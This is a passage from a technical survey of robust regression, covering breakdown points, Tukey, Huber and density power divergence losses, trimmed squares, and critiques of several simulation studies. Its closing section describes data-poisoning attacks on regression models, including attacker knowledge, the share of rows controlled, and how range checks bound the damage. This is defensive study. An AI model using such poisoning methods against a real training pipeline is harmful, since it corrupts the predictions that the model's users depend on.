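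Tukey's loss behaves differently in practice because its slope is zero beyond the cutoff. If training starts with predictions of zero, a row with a target of 1000 contributes no gradient and stays unfitted. This protects the fit, but only because training gets stuck before reaching the loss's global minimum. Correct rows with large targets also contribute no gradient at the start.

Two other remedies, iterative reweighting and trimming, fail when the model fits every row exactly, because they use the residuals to find bad rows. Iterative reweighting fits the model, gives less weight to rows with large residuals, and fits again. If the first fit is exact, all residuals are zero and the second fit is the same as the first. Trimming keeps only the rows that the model fits best, for example half of them. Take the points (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 1006), of which the last should be (3, 6).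 A straight line can pass through any two points, so every pair has a trimmed loss of zero, including the three pairs that contain the bad point. Keeping three points would identify the correct line, because no line passes through the bad point and two good ones. The subset must therefore contain more rows than the model has coefficients, which is impossible once there are more coefficients than rows.

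Large classifiers have the same problem. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained with many of the losses designed to handle wrong labels still overfit those labels late in training.

### Werner's simulation

Werner (2026), in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, tested these ideas by simulating linear regression with 50 training rows and between 5 and 5000 predictors, of which at most 20 affected the target. Werner contaminated 10%, 25% or 50% of the rows by adding 100 to their targets or, in separate runs, to a tenth of their inputs. The test data were always clean, and the results for each setting are averages over 500 runs.

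With wrong targets in the training data, the test error of the minimum-norm least-squares fit rose until there were as many predictors as rows, then fell steadily. Werner describes the error at 5000 predictors as comparable to that after training on clean data. Huber's loss gave a similar curve with a lower peak but did worse than least squares with many predictors. Tukey's loss never fitted the training data exactly, and its test error stayed roughly flat after the peak. Werner also tried sparse least trimmed squares, which combines trimming with a penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero, and a robust version of boosting, which builds a model from many small ones. Werner ran each method alone and also as a filter, followed by a minimum-norm fit to the rows it judged clean. Werner concludes that the minimum-norm least-squares fit outperformed every robust alternative.

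Wrong inputs hardly affected the interpolator. Adding 100 to a tenth of a row's inputs makes its squared length about a thousand times the usual value, so a tiny change in the coefficients is enough to fit the row's ordinary target.

Werner does not compare the methods with a constant prediction, but the design is simple enough to calculate one. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, split the error of a minimum-norm fit into the part of the signal that it misses and the part that comes from errors in the targets. In one of Werner's designs the 20 relevant coefficients are standard normal numbers, so the signal has a variance of about 20. With *m* bad rows and more than 51 predictors, the expected squared error is then

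20·(1 − 50/*p*) + *m*·100²/(*p* − 51).

This leaves out the ordinary noise, which would increase the second term by at most a fifth. The table gives the results, along with the corresponding least-squares formula for 20 predictors.

| Prediction rule | 5 bad rows of 50 | 12 bad rows | 25 bad rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, 20 predictors | 690 | 1,655 | 3,448 |
| Minimum norm, 60 predictors | 5,559 | 13,337 | 27,781 |
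| Minimum norm, 500 predictors | 129 | 285 | 575 |
| Minimum norm, 5000 predictors | 30 | 44 | 70 |
| Average of the training targets | 120 | 596 | 2,520 |
| Always 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The largest interpolator does much better than predicting the average of the contaminated targets, which has a breakdown point of zero, but worse than always predicting 0, the true average of the clean targets. Adding predictors would not change this, because by the formula the interpolator can do better than predicting 0 only if the mean squared error of the training targets is smaller than the variance of the signal. Here that error is at least 1000 and the variance is about 20. As *p* grows, the interpolator's error falls towards 20 from above, because the fit shrinks towards zero. Even with clean training data, 5000 predictors give an error of 19.8, which is 1% better than predicting 0.

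The calculation also casts doubt on the ranking, because a minimum-norm fit to 25 clean rows alone would have an error of 19.9 at 5000 predictors, against 30 or more for the fit to all the rows. Any filter that removed the bad rows should therefore have beaten that fit. The Huber and Tukey fits may also have done worse than they could have, because Werner used the standard cutoffs of 1.345 and 4.685. These suit noise of size 1, but the noise in this design had a typical size between 2 and 14. Unless the software rescaled the residuals, both methods treated many correct rows as outliers.

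At 50% contamination, sparse trimming alone had an error of around 5000 at every model size. It probably picked the wrong half of the data in about half the runs, since the two halves differ only by the offset and nothing in the data identifies the bad one. Picking the wrong half makes predictions about 100 too high and the squared error about 10,000, so the average over all runs would be about 5000.

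The dilution also depends on the predictors being centered on zero. In another set of runs, the predictors had a mean of 5. Their shared component then acts like a constant term, which the fit learns from all the rows, including the bad ones, so the predictions move towards the contaminated average regardless of the number of predictors. This agrees with Werner's curves, where the interpolator's error with wrong targets stayed near its small-model level after the peak. Werner nevertheless concludes that centering made no difference.

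A fixed offset cannot test a zero breakdown point, which is a worst-case claim about what happens as the offset grows without limit. Werner also ran a second offset, 10,000, with 200 training rows, and reports curves of the same shape with clearly larger values. According to the formula, with 20 bad rows and 4000 predictors, the larger offset raises the expected squared error from 72 to about 526,000, so a typical prediction is off by about 725 when the signal has a typical size of 4.5. When 10% or 25% of the targets were wrong by 10,000, Huber's loss had its lowest error with just the 20 relevant predictors, and its error only grew as Werner added more.

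### Spikes and spread-out errors

A model can fit wrong training targets exactly and still predict well on new inputs. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, constructs a classifier that stores the training set as a lookup table. It returns the recorded label for any input in the table and otherwise takes a majority vote among the training rows with the same value of the one relevant feature. On an artificial task with 4096 training rows and about 15% wrong labels, its error rate on new inputs was 0.1 percentage points above the best possible. Copying the label of the nearest training row, which also fits the training data almost perfectly, was 12.5 points above it. The same construction works for regression if a median replaces the vote. It fits every target, but about half of the rows in a group with the same feature value must be corrupted to ruin its predictions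 at new inputs.

Zhu and Lu prove that every exact linear fit contains the same error along the directions that the training inputs span. If one target is wrong by *D* and the others are exact, their argument implies that, for *p* uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, the average squared error on new data is at least *D*² divided by the squared length of the bad row's inputs, or about *D*²/*p*. This bound grows without limit as *D* grows, so every exact linear fit has a breakdown point of zero, not only the one with the smallest norm.

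A ReLU network can act more like the lookup table, because a few units can form a narrow spike around one input. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) uses such spikes in a proof about an idealized learner that draws its weights at random from all the settings that fit every training target. An adversary sees the inputs and then shifts *m* of the *n* targets by a bounded amount. If a small network can represent the true function, the share of new inputs with a wrong prediction is at most about *m*/*n* times factors that depend on the network's size, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. This bound depends only logarithmically on the size of the shifts, although the permitted range of the weights must grow with that size.

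This does offer protection, but the bound limits only the number of wrong predictions, not the size of the errors. A spike of height *D* that covers a share *q* of the inputs adds about *qD*² to the mean squared error, an amount that grows without limit as *D* increases. Madhow and Wang can convert their result into a bound on the average error if they clip the network's output to a known range.

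Requiring a fit to be smooth discourages narrow spikes. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, study exact fits that are nearly as smooth as possible, for a fixed number of inputs and a certain range of smoothness. Such a fit is wrong throughout a neighborhood around a noisy row. These neighborhoods cover enough of the input space to keep the excess error above a positive constant however many rows there are. The theorem assumes light-tailed noise, so the harm does not require gross errors. For networks with one input and one hidden layer, Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, prove that the minimum-norm exact fit has a moderate absolute error but a catastrophic squared error.

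Experiments with trained networks look more favorable. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained image classifiers on 2800 cats and 2800 dogs with correct labels, plus 1400 cars that they labeled "cat" or "dog" at random. Small and shallow networks became worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorized the cars, while large, deep networks did best after memorizing every car. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found a similar pattern in arithmetic problems with some wrong answers, where networks kept improving as they grew past the size needed to fit every wrong answer. Both studies involve classification, however, so the size of each error is capped in advance, as it is by the fixed offset in Werner's simulation.

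## Training objectives with a positive breakdown point, and what they deliver

One row with an extreme input can force a least-squares, absolute-deviation or Huber fit through its target, because those losses keep rising as the residual grows. To withstand such rows, an objective must limit how much a badly fitted row can add to it. Tukey's loss and the density power divergence level off for large residuals, and trimming leaves the worst-fitted rows out of the sum.

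### Tukey's loss

Divide a residual by the noise scale and call the result *z*. Tukey's loss is

1 − (1 − *z*²/*k*²)³ for *z* between −*k* and *k*, and exactly 1 outside that range.

The score of Tukey's biweight loss is the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly a point pulls on the fit. It grows with the scaled residual *z*, peaks near *z* = 2.1 for the usual cutoff of *k* = 4.685, and falls to zero at the cutoff. Statisticians call such a loss redescending.

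The second section proved that one bad row can ruin any fit with a non-decreasing score. A row with a huge input must have a tiny score, and when the score is non-decreasing, this forces the residual to be tiny too. With Tukey's loss, the score is also zero for every residual beyond the cutoff, so the line can miss such a row by any distance beyond the cutoff.

In a large sample, this objective tolerates up to about 47% bad rows, whether their targets or their inputs are wrong, because no row's loss can exceed 1. Suppose *m* of the *n* rows are bad. At the true line, the bad rows add at most *m* to the total loss, and good rows with normally distributed noise add about 0.12 each. A line whose coefficients have gone to infinity can fit all the bad rows with zero loss, but it has a loss of 1 on every good row except perhaps one that it passes through. The true line therefore has the lower total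 loss as long as *m* + 0.12(*n* − *m*) is below *n* − *m*, which holds for *m* up to about 0.47*n*.

This count assumes a known noise scale and a search that finds the global minimum, and both are hard to guarantee. If 1% of targets are wrong by 1000σ, the Gaussian estimate of the scale is about 99.5σ, as the third section showed, and a cutoff of 4.685 such scales lets errors of up to 466σ affect the fit. Gradient descent can also stop at a worse minimum. For example, if 1000 is added to the last target of the five points on *y* = 2*x*, the line through (3, 6) and (4, 1008) misses the other three points by at least 1000. Those three points contribute nothing to the gradient, so gradient descent that starts at this line stays there, although its loss is 3 and the true line's is 1. A common remedy, MM-estimation, starts from a different estimator with a high breakdown point and uses it to set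 the scale.

### A power instead of a logarithm

Maximum likelihood charges −log *p* for a row to which the model gives density *p*, and this charge has no upper limit. The density power divergence, or beta-divergence, which Basu and colleagues introduced in 1998, uses the power *p*^β instead, with β usually between 0 and 1. Apart from a constant, a row costs

(integral of *p*^(1+β) over all possible targets) − (1 + 1/β)·*p*^β.

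As *p* goes to zero, so does *p*^β, leaving only the first term of the objective. That term grows as the model's density narrows, which normally keeps the fit from shrinking σ just to raise *p* at a few well-fitted rows. As β goes to zero, the objective becomes ordinary maximum likelihood.

For Gaussian noise, Ghosh and Jana work out the average loss, in which each row has a weight *w* = exp(−β*r*²/2σ²):

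1/β + (σ√2π)^(−β) · [1/√(1+β) − (1 + 1/β)·(average of *w*)].

Differentiating shows that a row's pull on its own prediction is proportional to *r*·*w*. The weight *w* falls exponentially in the square of the residual *r*, much faster than *r* grows. The table compares the pulls, with residuals in units of σ and all pulls scaled to agree for small residuals.

| Residual | Squared | Huber (1.345) | Tukey (4.685) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
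|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.345 | 1.04 | 1.91 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.345 | 0 | 1.43 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.345 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.000003 |

With β = 0.1, a row that is off by five noise scales still influences the fit more than it would under the Huber loss.

The fit also estimates σ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

σ² = (sum of *w*·*r*²) / (sum of *w* − *n*β/(1+β)^1.5).

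The subtraction corrects for the weight that uncorrupted rows lose. (Ghosh and Jana mistakenly print the exponent as 1, but this does not affect their experiments because they minimize the loss numerically.) For the ten measurements in which 2600 replaced 26, β = 0.3 gives a center of 18.2 and a scale of 4.3. The weights are 0.73 for the value 12, almost 1 for 18, and zero to more than 20,000 decimal places for 2600. Maximum likelihood with Gaussian noise gave a center of 276.4 and a scale of 774.5.

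### Trimming, step by step

Least trimmed squares minimizes the sum of the *h* smallest of the *n* squared residuals. Rousseeuw proposed it in 1984 together with least median of squares, which minimizes the median squared residual.

There are two ways to break it. With *n* − *h* + 1 bad rows, every subset of *h* rows contains at least one of them. With *h* − *p* + 1 bad rows, where *p* is the number of coefficients, a wrong plane can pass through all of them and *p* − 1 good rows, which makes *h* exact fits and a trimmed loss of zero. The breakdown point is the smaller of the two counts divided by *n*. The best subset size is *n*/2 rounded down plus (*p* + 1)/2 rounded down, and it gives a breakdown point of

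((*n* − *p*)/2, rounded down, plus 1) / *n*.

For 50 rows and 5 coefficients, the best subset size is 28 rows, which gives a breakdown point of 23/50. In the 2026 simulation paper, Werner reports the subset size as the breakdown point, which would give 28 instead of 23/50.

Finding the best subset exactly requires searching an enormous number of subsets, so the usual algorithm takes concentration steps. It fits the model to a small random subset, computes the residuals for all rows, keeps the *h* rows with the smallest residuals, refits, and repeats. Neither choosing the smallest residuals nor refitting can raise the trimmed loss, so the loss falls until the subset stops changing.

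The algorithm can stop at the wrong line. Take the five points again, with *h* = 4, and start from a line through two of them. Six of the ten pairs contain only good points, and starting from any of them gives the line *y* = 2*x*, so the bad row has the largest residual and the algorithm drops it. The other four pairs contain the bad point, and from each of them the algorithm stops after dropping a good row. If it starts from the first and last points, for example, the next subset is the rows at 0, 1, 2 and 4. The least-squares line fitted to these four rows has residuals of 200, −57, −314 and 171. The good row at 3 has a residual of −571, so it stays out and the algorithm stops, at a trimmed loss of 171,429 instead of zero. The chance that ten random starts all fail is about 1 in 10,000, so restarts solve the problem with little computation when the model is a straight line.

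For a neural network, each refit is a full training run. Werner therefore recomputes the subset in every epoch and takes a single gradient step on it, but notes that this step can overshoot and make the fit worse. Werner's Proposition 3.2 covers a similar method, which computes every row's gradient, drops the *n* − *h* largest, and averages the rest. It gives a breakdown point of (*n* − *h* + 1)/*n* for wrong targets. A row's gradient grows with its residual, so a row whose target is far enough off always has one of the largest gradients and is dropped. If there are *n* − *h* + 1 such rows, at least one remains in the average.

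The proof covers only huge errors in the targets. The gradient of a moderately wrong target can remain among the *h* shortest, and the proof does not bound the combined effect of many such targets. Werner describes an extreme case in which an attacker sees the predictions during training and can keep changing half of the targets. Suppose half of the rows are trimmed and the prediction is 2 above the honest targets. The attacker sets the corrupted targets 1 above the prediction. Their losses are then smaller than those of the honest rows, so training drops the honest rows and raises the prediction. The attacker then repeats the move.

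Penalizing the size of the weights gives a firmer guarantee. *Sparse Regression Distilled from a Single Robust Fit* (2026) describes sparse least trimmed squares, which adds a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, and reports a breakdown point of (*n* − *h* + 1)/*n* that does not depend on *p*. If at least *h* rows are good, setting all coefficients to zero gives an objective no larger than the sum of the squared good targets, whatever the bad rows contain. Any fit whose penalty exceeds that sum has a higher objective, so the penalty at the best fit cannot exceed it. This argument does not require a linear model, so it also applies to the global minimum of a network trained with a trimmed loss and a weight penalty. With a weak penalty, however, the limit on the weights is very loose.

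Two recent variants change what least trimmed squares drops. *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (2026) replaces the fixed number of dropped rows with a fixed penalty for each dropped row. Rows with large enough residuals then contribute a constant, as in Tukey's loss, and their number depends on the data. *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026) works on single cells of the table, and proves the same breakdown point of (*n* − *h* + 1)/*n* when the share of bad cells is counted within each column. This addresses the problem from the first section, in which a few bad cells in every column spoil most of the rows.

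### What robustness costs on clean data

The efficiency of a method is the variance of the least-squares estimate on clean bell-curve data divided by the variance of the method's own estimate. An efficiency of 50% means that the method needs twice as many rows for the same accuracy. For large samples it depends only on the score ψ:

efficiency = (average of *z*·ψ(*z*))² / (average of ψ(*z*)²),

where *z* is a standard normal number. For absolute deviations, ψ is ±1, the average of |*z*| is 0.80, and the efficiency is 64%. For trimming, ψ is *z* for the rows it keeps and zero for the others. For the density power divergence, the formula simplifies to ((1 + 2β)/(1 + β)²)^1.5.

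The breakdown points in the table are for linear models with many rows and normally distributed noise. Those for Tukey's loss and the density power divergence assume that the noise scale is known.

| Objective | Breakdown point, wrong targets only | Breakdown point, wrong inputs too | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Least absolute deviations | at most about 25% for a line with an intercept | 0 | 64% |
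| Huber, cutoff 1.345 | same as absolute deviations | 0 | 95% |
| Tukey, cutoff 4.685 | 47% | 47% | 95% |
| Least median of squares | 50% | 50% | tends to 0 |
| Least trimmed squares, half dropped | 50% | 50% | 7% |
| Least trimmed squares, a quarter dropped | 25% | 25% | 28% |
| Density power divergence, β = 0.3 | 47% | 47% | 92% |

Half-trimming needs 14 times as many rows as least squares for the same accuracy. Least median of squares is even less efficient in large samples. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of rows instead of the square root, so halving the error takes eight times as many rows instead of four. The usual fix is to run ordinary least squares afterward on all rows whose residuals under the trimmed fit are not unusually large.

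The table's results for Tukey's loss and the density power divergence assume that the noise scale is known, and under that assumption both seem to have almost no drawbacks by comparison. Estimating the scale together with the fit is harder, and this step causes difficulty in the proof for networks.

### Why the beta-weighted loss can withstand half the targets

The third section covered the part of Ghosh and Jana's Theorem 5.1 which states that maximum likelihood has a breakdown point of zero. The other part states that the density power divergence has a breakdown point of one half for 0 < β ≤ 1, with σ estimated from the data. The proof below adds one assumption to the published theorem.

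At each training input, let a share 1 − ε of the targets be clean, meaning the true prediction plus noise from a symmetric density with a single peak. The remaining share ε is bad. The extra assumption is that each bad target is a clean target plus an error independent of the noise. The question is whether the best fit can diverge as these errors go to infinity.

Write *f* for the noise density in units of the noise scale. Apart from a constant, the average loss at one input is

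σ^(−β) · [*S* − (1 + 1/β)·*A*],

where *S* is the integral of *f*^(1+β), and *A* is the average of *f*(*r*/σ)^β over the targets at that input. Let *H*(σ) be the value of *A* when all targets are honest and the prediction is correct. Since the noise is symmetric with one peak, any other prediction gives a smaller average. Bad targets are shifted honest ones, so the average over them cannot exceed *H*(σ) either.

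First, consider the true function with the true noise scale σ₀. There *H*(σ₀) equals *S*, the honest targets contribute (1 − ε)*S* to *A*, and the contribution of the bad ones goes to zero. The loss tends to

−σ₀^(−β) · *S* · (1 − (1 + β)ε)/β,

which is negative for every ε below 1/(1 + β), and therefore for every ε below one half when β is at most 1.

If the fitted σ went to infinity, the loss would go to zero, because both *S* and *A* are bounded. The true function has a negative loss, so the best fit keeps σ bounded.

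Suppose instead that σ stays bounded but the prediction at some input goes to infinity. The clean targets at that input stop contributing, so *A* is at most ε*H*(σ) in the limit. The true function with the same σ has *A* = (1 − ε)*H*(σ). At every other input *A* is at most (1 − ε)*H*(σ), because no prediction can stay close to both the clean targets and targets that go to infinity. Switching to the true function therefore lowers the loss whenever ε < 1 − ε, so the best fit cannot break down when ε is below one half. At exactly one half the two groups contribute equally, and above it the loss favors the corrupted targets.

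Ghosh and Jana's proof assumes that the bad targets contribute nothing whenever the fit breaks down, which is wrong if the predictions move with those targets. With that contribution set to zero, the remaining inequality holds up to ε = 1/(1 + β). For β = 0.1, this would mean that the fit withstands 91% contamination, although no method that moves with the data can withstand more than 50%.

The gap matters when the bad targets are less spread out than the noise in the clean ones. If β = 0.3 and 40% of the targets scatter around one distant value, the loss formula for Gaussian noise implies that the best fit follows the bad group once its spread is less than about a twelfth of the clean noise. Ghosh and Jana's conditions permit this, so the theorem is false as published. One counterexample has clean noise of 100 and bad targets uniform between *m* and *m* + 1. Such bad values are common. For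 example, a database that stores 9999 for every missing value produces a group with no spread.

### The floor under the noise scale

Ghosh and Jana require σ to stay above some small positive number. Without this floor the loss can fall without limit. Suppose the network fits a share *q* of the rows exactly, and let σ shrink. The exactly fitted rows keep a weight of 1 and the weights of all others vanish, so the loss approaches

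1/β + (σ√2π)^(−β) · [1/√(1+β) − (1 + 1/β)·*q*].

The factor in front grows without limit as σ goes to zero, so the loss goes to minus infinity if the bracket is negative, which happens when

*q* > β/(1 + β)^1.5.

The threshold is 9% of the rows for β = 0.1, 20% for β = 0.3, 27% for β = 0.5 and 35% for β = 1. A straight line through noisy measurements never fits that many rows exactly, but a constant can, for example when a third of the days in a rainfall record have zero rain. For the same reason, a tight enough group of bad targets can determine the fit at β = 0.3 when it makes up only slightly more than 20% of the data.

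A lower bound on σ keeps the loss from falling without limit, but it does not always stop σ from collapsing to that bound. Ghosh and Jana set the bound at 0.001. With β = 0.3 and noise of 0.1 in the clean rows, the true function has a loss of about −1.1, while a network that fits every row exactly, with σ at the bound, has a loss of −17.5. At that σ, fitting just 37% of the rows exactly gives a lower loss than the true function. For a network large enough to fit every training point, the global minimum of this objective therefore fits all the outliers too.

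This problem does not arise in the theorem because it assumes a distribution of targets at every training input, which no single prediction can fit exactly. Real data usually have one target per input. The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the true function, that its weights are unique apart from symmetries such as swapping hidden units, that the inputs are correct, and that training reaches the lowest minimum. Ghosh and Jana's algorithm, which alternates between updating the weights and updating σ, has a weaker guarantee, which is that the loss never rises and its gradient is zero at the limit points.

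### Ghosh and Jana's experiments

Ghosh and Jana ran experiments on seven artificial functions and three real data sets. For each function, they generated 1000 data sets, replaced the noise in 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the rows with draws from a different distribution, and measured the squared error on clean test data.

Function 3 is a wave whose frequency changes across the interval from 0 to 1, observed at 800 points with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The contaminated errors have mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The network has five hidden layers of 50 units. Since the test targets contain noise too, no method can get an expected mean squared error below 0.01.

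| β | Efficiency in theory | Test error, clean data | Test error, 30% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | 100% | 0.0126 | 0.4102 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.0127 | 0.3148 |
| 0.3 | 92% | 0.0131 | 0.0140 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.0138 | 0.0145 |
| 0.7 | 76% | 0.0148 | 0.0150 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.0164 | 0.0159 |

Least squares fails as expected. With 30% of the errors centered on 2 and the rest on 0, the average error is 0.6, so the fitted curve lies about 0.6 too high. This shift and the noise in the test targets account for 0.37 of its test error of 0.41. On clean data, the robust objectives lose somewhat more accuracy relative to least squares than theory predicts. After subtracting the unavoidable 0.01, their error is 1.2 times that of least squares for β = 0.3 and 2.5 times for β = 1, while the efficiencies predict 1.1 and 1.5.

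With β = 0.1, training removes less than a quarter of the least-squares error, even though the breakdown point under Theorem 5.1 is the same as for β = 0.3. The cause is the loss itself rather than bad luck in training. If the network can shift all its predictions by a constant, a wrong curve is a better minimum than the true function. The loss is about 1.3 for a curve that lies 0.5 too high with a σ of about 1, and about 2.4 for the true function with a σ close to the noise level of the clean data. At 20% contamination the two losses are nearly equal, and the measured error of 0.1156 lies between those at 10% and 30%.

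By the same formula, the true function would again score best under this objective if the planted errors were more than about five times larger, so errors of 10 would do less harm than errors of 2. A breakdown point describes errors that go to infinity, which this objective handles best. The threshold breakdown point is more informative here. Ke and Avella Medina define it in *The Threshold Breakdown Point* as the smallest contaminated fraction that can cause a given deviation.

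Function 6 is a sum of three bumps on a square with sides from −1 to 1, sampled at 200 points with noise of 0.05. Here the contaminated rows have targets around 10 and also wrong inputs, drawn from a square ten times as wide. Theorem 5.1 does not cover wrong inputs, so this experiment goes beyond the theory.

| Training loss | Function 3, clean | Function 3, 30% | Function 6, clean | Function 6, 30% |
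|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.0126 | 0.4102 | 0.0048 | 0.2300 |
| Absolute | 0.0137 | 0.0256 | 0.0052 | 0.2201 |
| Huber | 0.0131 | 0.0667 | 0.0044 | 0.2244 |
| Tukey | 0.0132 | 0.0181 | 0.0066 | 0.0126 |
| Trimmed squares | 0.0126 | 0.4102 | 0.0048 | 0.6594 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0127 | 0.3148 | 0.0042 | 0.0913 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.0131 | 0.0140 | 0.0045 | 0.0080 |

The pattern fits the theory for linear models. The absolute and Huber losses help considerably when only the targets are wrong, but hardly at all when the inputs are wrong too. The two objectives that level off remain robust in both cases.

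The comparison provides little evidence about trimmed squares, the one older method that shares the breakdown point of one half. Its results match those of least squares to four decimal places on function 3 and are almost as close on every other function except 6. Dropping 30% of the rows should have removed most of the bad ones, but Ghosh and Jana chose the number of dropped rows by an adaptive rule from earlier work, which apparently dropped almost none.

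Function 7, with seven inputs, 200 rows and a network of 2011 weights, comes closest to the interpolating networks of the previous section. Least squares nearly memorizes the data, reaching a training error of 0.023 although the noise has a variance of 1. At 30% contamination the absolute loss also nearly memorizes the data, and its test error is 14.4, against 23.3 for least squares and 3.1 for β = 0.3. The β = 0.3 objective probably does better because rows with large residuals have no influence on training and so are never fitted, the reason given earlier for Tukey's loss in such networks. Tukey's own error on clean data is 13.7, close to the 14.5 from always predicting zero, so its training seems to have stalled at the start. None of the methods does really well, since always predicting the average clean target would give about 2.6 and the best result on clean data is 2.1.

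Ghosh and Jana planted no errors in the real data, which they used to predict airfoil noise, concrete strength and Boston house prices. They used tenfold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the rest, and left the largest fifth of the test errors out of the score. The best β reduced the error by 22%, 22% and 16% compared with least squares. On the airfoil data, Tukey's loss had an error of 0.114, against 0.113 for the best β. These gains somewhat overstate the advantage of robust methods, because the score ignores the rows that these methods are most likely to fit badly, and because Ghosh and Jana chose the best β by the same score they report.

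### Werner's 15,552 configurations

The broadest test of robust losses in regression networks is the simulation in Werner's 2022 paper. It combines three data sizes (150 rows with 5 inputs, 500 with 20, and 1000 with 50) with three kinds of true function. The data are either clean or contaminated with wrong targets, wrong inputs or wrong single cells. The contaminated share is 10%, 25% or 40%, and the wrong values are centered on 10, 100 or 1000. The networks are shallow or deep, with sigmoid or softplus units (softplus is a smooth version of ReLU). The six losses are squared, Huber, Tukey, and squared with 10%, 25% or 50% of the rows trimmed. Werner ran each setting on 100 data sets, with raw targets and again with targets rescaled to between 0 and 1.

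The squared loss and the 10% trimmed loss degraded most, and in some settings the squared loss had a test error more than a million times that of the robust losses. With sigmoid units, wrong inputs increased the error only slightly, and only on small data sets, but sigmoid units did not protect against wrong targets. With softplus units, wrong inputs led to large errors, and fewer networks finished training.

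Trimming half of the rows was among the best methods at high contamination, and with softplus units it was often one of the few that converged. Trimming a quarter sometimes failed at 40% contamination, as expected from its breakdown point, and occasionally at 25%. Huber's loss did well with rescaled targets and sigmoid units, though a large group of outliers could still control the direction of the updates. Werner recommends replacing the squared loss with Huber's loss or a trimmed loss, and considers Tukey's loss unsuitable for networks.

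That last conclusion contradicts Ghosh and Jana, who found Tukey's loss to be the closest competitor. The cutoff probably explains the difference. Werner kept it at 4.685 in the units of the targets. With rescaled targets, hardly any residual exceeds 1, and at a residual of 1 Tukey's score is within 9% of that of the squared loss, so Tukey's loss could not reject any observations. With raw targets and softplus units, every residual in some of the hardest settings lay beyond the cutoff after one or two epochs, so all gradients were zero and the software reported convergence. For Huber's loss, Werner reset the cutoff to the median absolute residual at every iteration, so the simulation compares a scaled Huber loss with an unscaled Tukey loss.

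The averages include only networks that finished training with a finite error, so a method that often fails can look good on its few successes. Rescaling uses the largest and smallest targets, including bad ones. If the correct targets lie between −5 and 5 and a bad one is 1000, the correct ones end up in about 1% of the new range, and even a useless fit has a small squared error. In some settings, no method that drops whole rows can work. With 50 inputs and 10% of all cells wrong, for example, fewer than one row in 200 is free of errors.

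### Other comparisons, and the choice of tuning constant

*Alternate loss functions and regression models that achieve robustness to outliers* (2026) fits a straight line to 1500 points, of which 500 are outliers. With Huber's loss, the slope was off by 23.3% and the intercept by 93.5%. The paper's two proposed losses did better, which it attributes to their closeness to the absolute loss. A line fitted by absolute deviations has a breakdown point of about a quarter, and the second section reported the same limit for any loss that stays within a fixed distance of the absolute value. Here a third of the points are outliers, so a good result depends on where they lie.

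*Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression* (2026) searches for a formula instead of training a network. It compared the mean squared error, the mean absolute error and the median absolute error, which has the same minimum as least median of squares, on four benchmark functions. Both absolute-error objectives beat the mean squared error with 5 outliers in the data and with 20. With 20, the median absolute error did at least as well as the mean absolute error. This is the order expected from the breakdown points, though both papers test their own methods on a handful of problems.

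Each of these objectives requires choosing a cutoff, a trimming share or β. *Sparse Regression Distilled from a Single Robust Fit* stresses that this choice must also be made robustly. For example, suppose the validation data for Function 3 have the same 30% contamination as the training data. The true curve then has a mean squared validation error of about 1.51, and a curve that is 0.6 too high has one of 1.15, because the mean of the contaminated targets minimizes the squared error. Ordinary validation would therefore pick β = 0. If we drop the largest fifth of the validation errors, as Ghosh and Jana suggest, the true curve has a mean error of about 0.15 and the shifted one about 0.37.

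## Deliberate poisoning of regression training data

The gross-error model lets bad rows come from any distribution, including one that an attacker chooses to make the regression fail. Security researchers call this attack data poisoning. A poisoned row moves the fit by the same algebra as a mistyped one, but the attacker usually has to get it past checks on incoming data, which rule out the enormous values that give least squares a breakdown point of zero.

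### What the attacker controls

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, argue that poisoning is becoming easier because many models are regularly retrained on data from outsiders, such as readings from patients' own devices. They distinguish availability attacks, which make predictions worse everywhere, from integrity attacks, which change only particular predictions.

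Their attacker adds rows, while the breakdown definition in the first section is based on replacing them. Adding leaves the genuine rows in place, so it takes ten added values to ruin the median of ten numbers, but only five replaced ones. In both cases, half of the final file is bad.

White-box attackers know the training data and the model, while black-box attackers collect similar data and prepare the poison on their own model. Jagielski and colleagues found little difference between the two attacks' results. In ten of twelve comparisons, the black-box error was 0.89 to 1.30 times the white-box error.

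Researchers disagree about how many rows an attacker can realistically poison. Jagielski and colleagues stop at 20% of the training set, since an attacker usually controls only a small share of the contributors. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, go up to 45%. They argue that organizations buy their sensors from a few suppliers, so one vulnerability can expose many devices with almost no extra effort.

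### Range checks and maximum bias

If nobody checks the training data, an attacker can set one prediction to any value by changing a single row, and this takes no skill. Replacing the 26 with 336 in the ten measurements from the first section makes their mean 50. In the five-point line from the second section, adding 153 to the last target raises the prediction at that point from 8 to 100.

A range check rejects the 336 if the measurements are percentages. Suppose that all targets must lie in a range of width *R* and that the attacker controls a fraction ε of them. Replacing those rows changes their own average by at most *R*, and they make up a fraction ε of the data, so the overall mean moves by at most

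ε*R*.

As with the clipped mean in the first section, breakdown is now impossible, and the maximum bias matters instead. One bad row in ten can move the mean of a set of percentages by at most 10 points. The worst case for the actual data, replacing the 12 with 100, moves the mean by 8.8 points and the median by 1.5.

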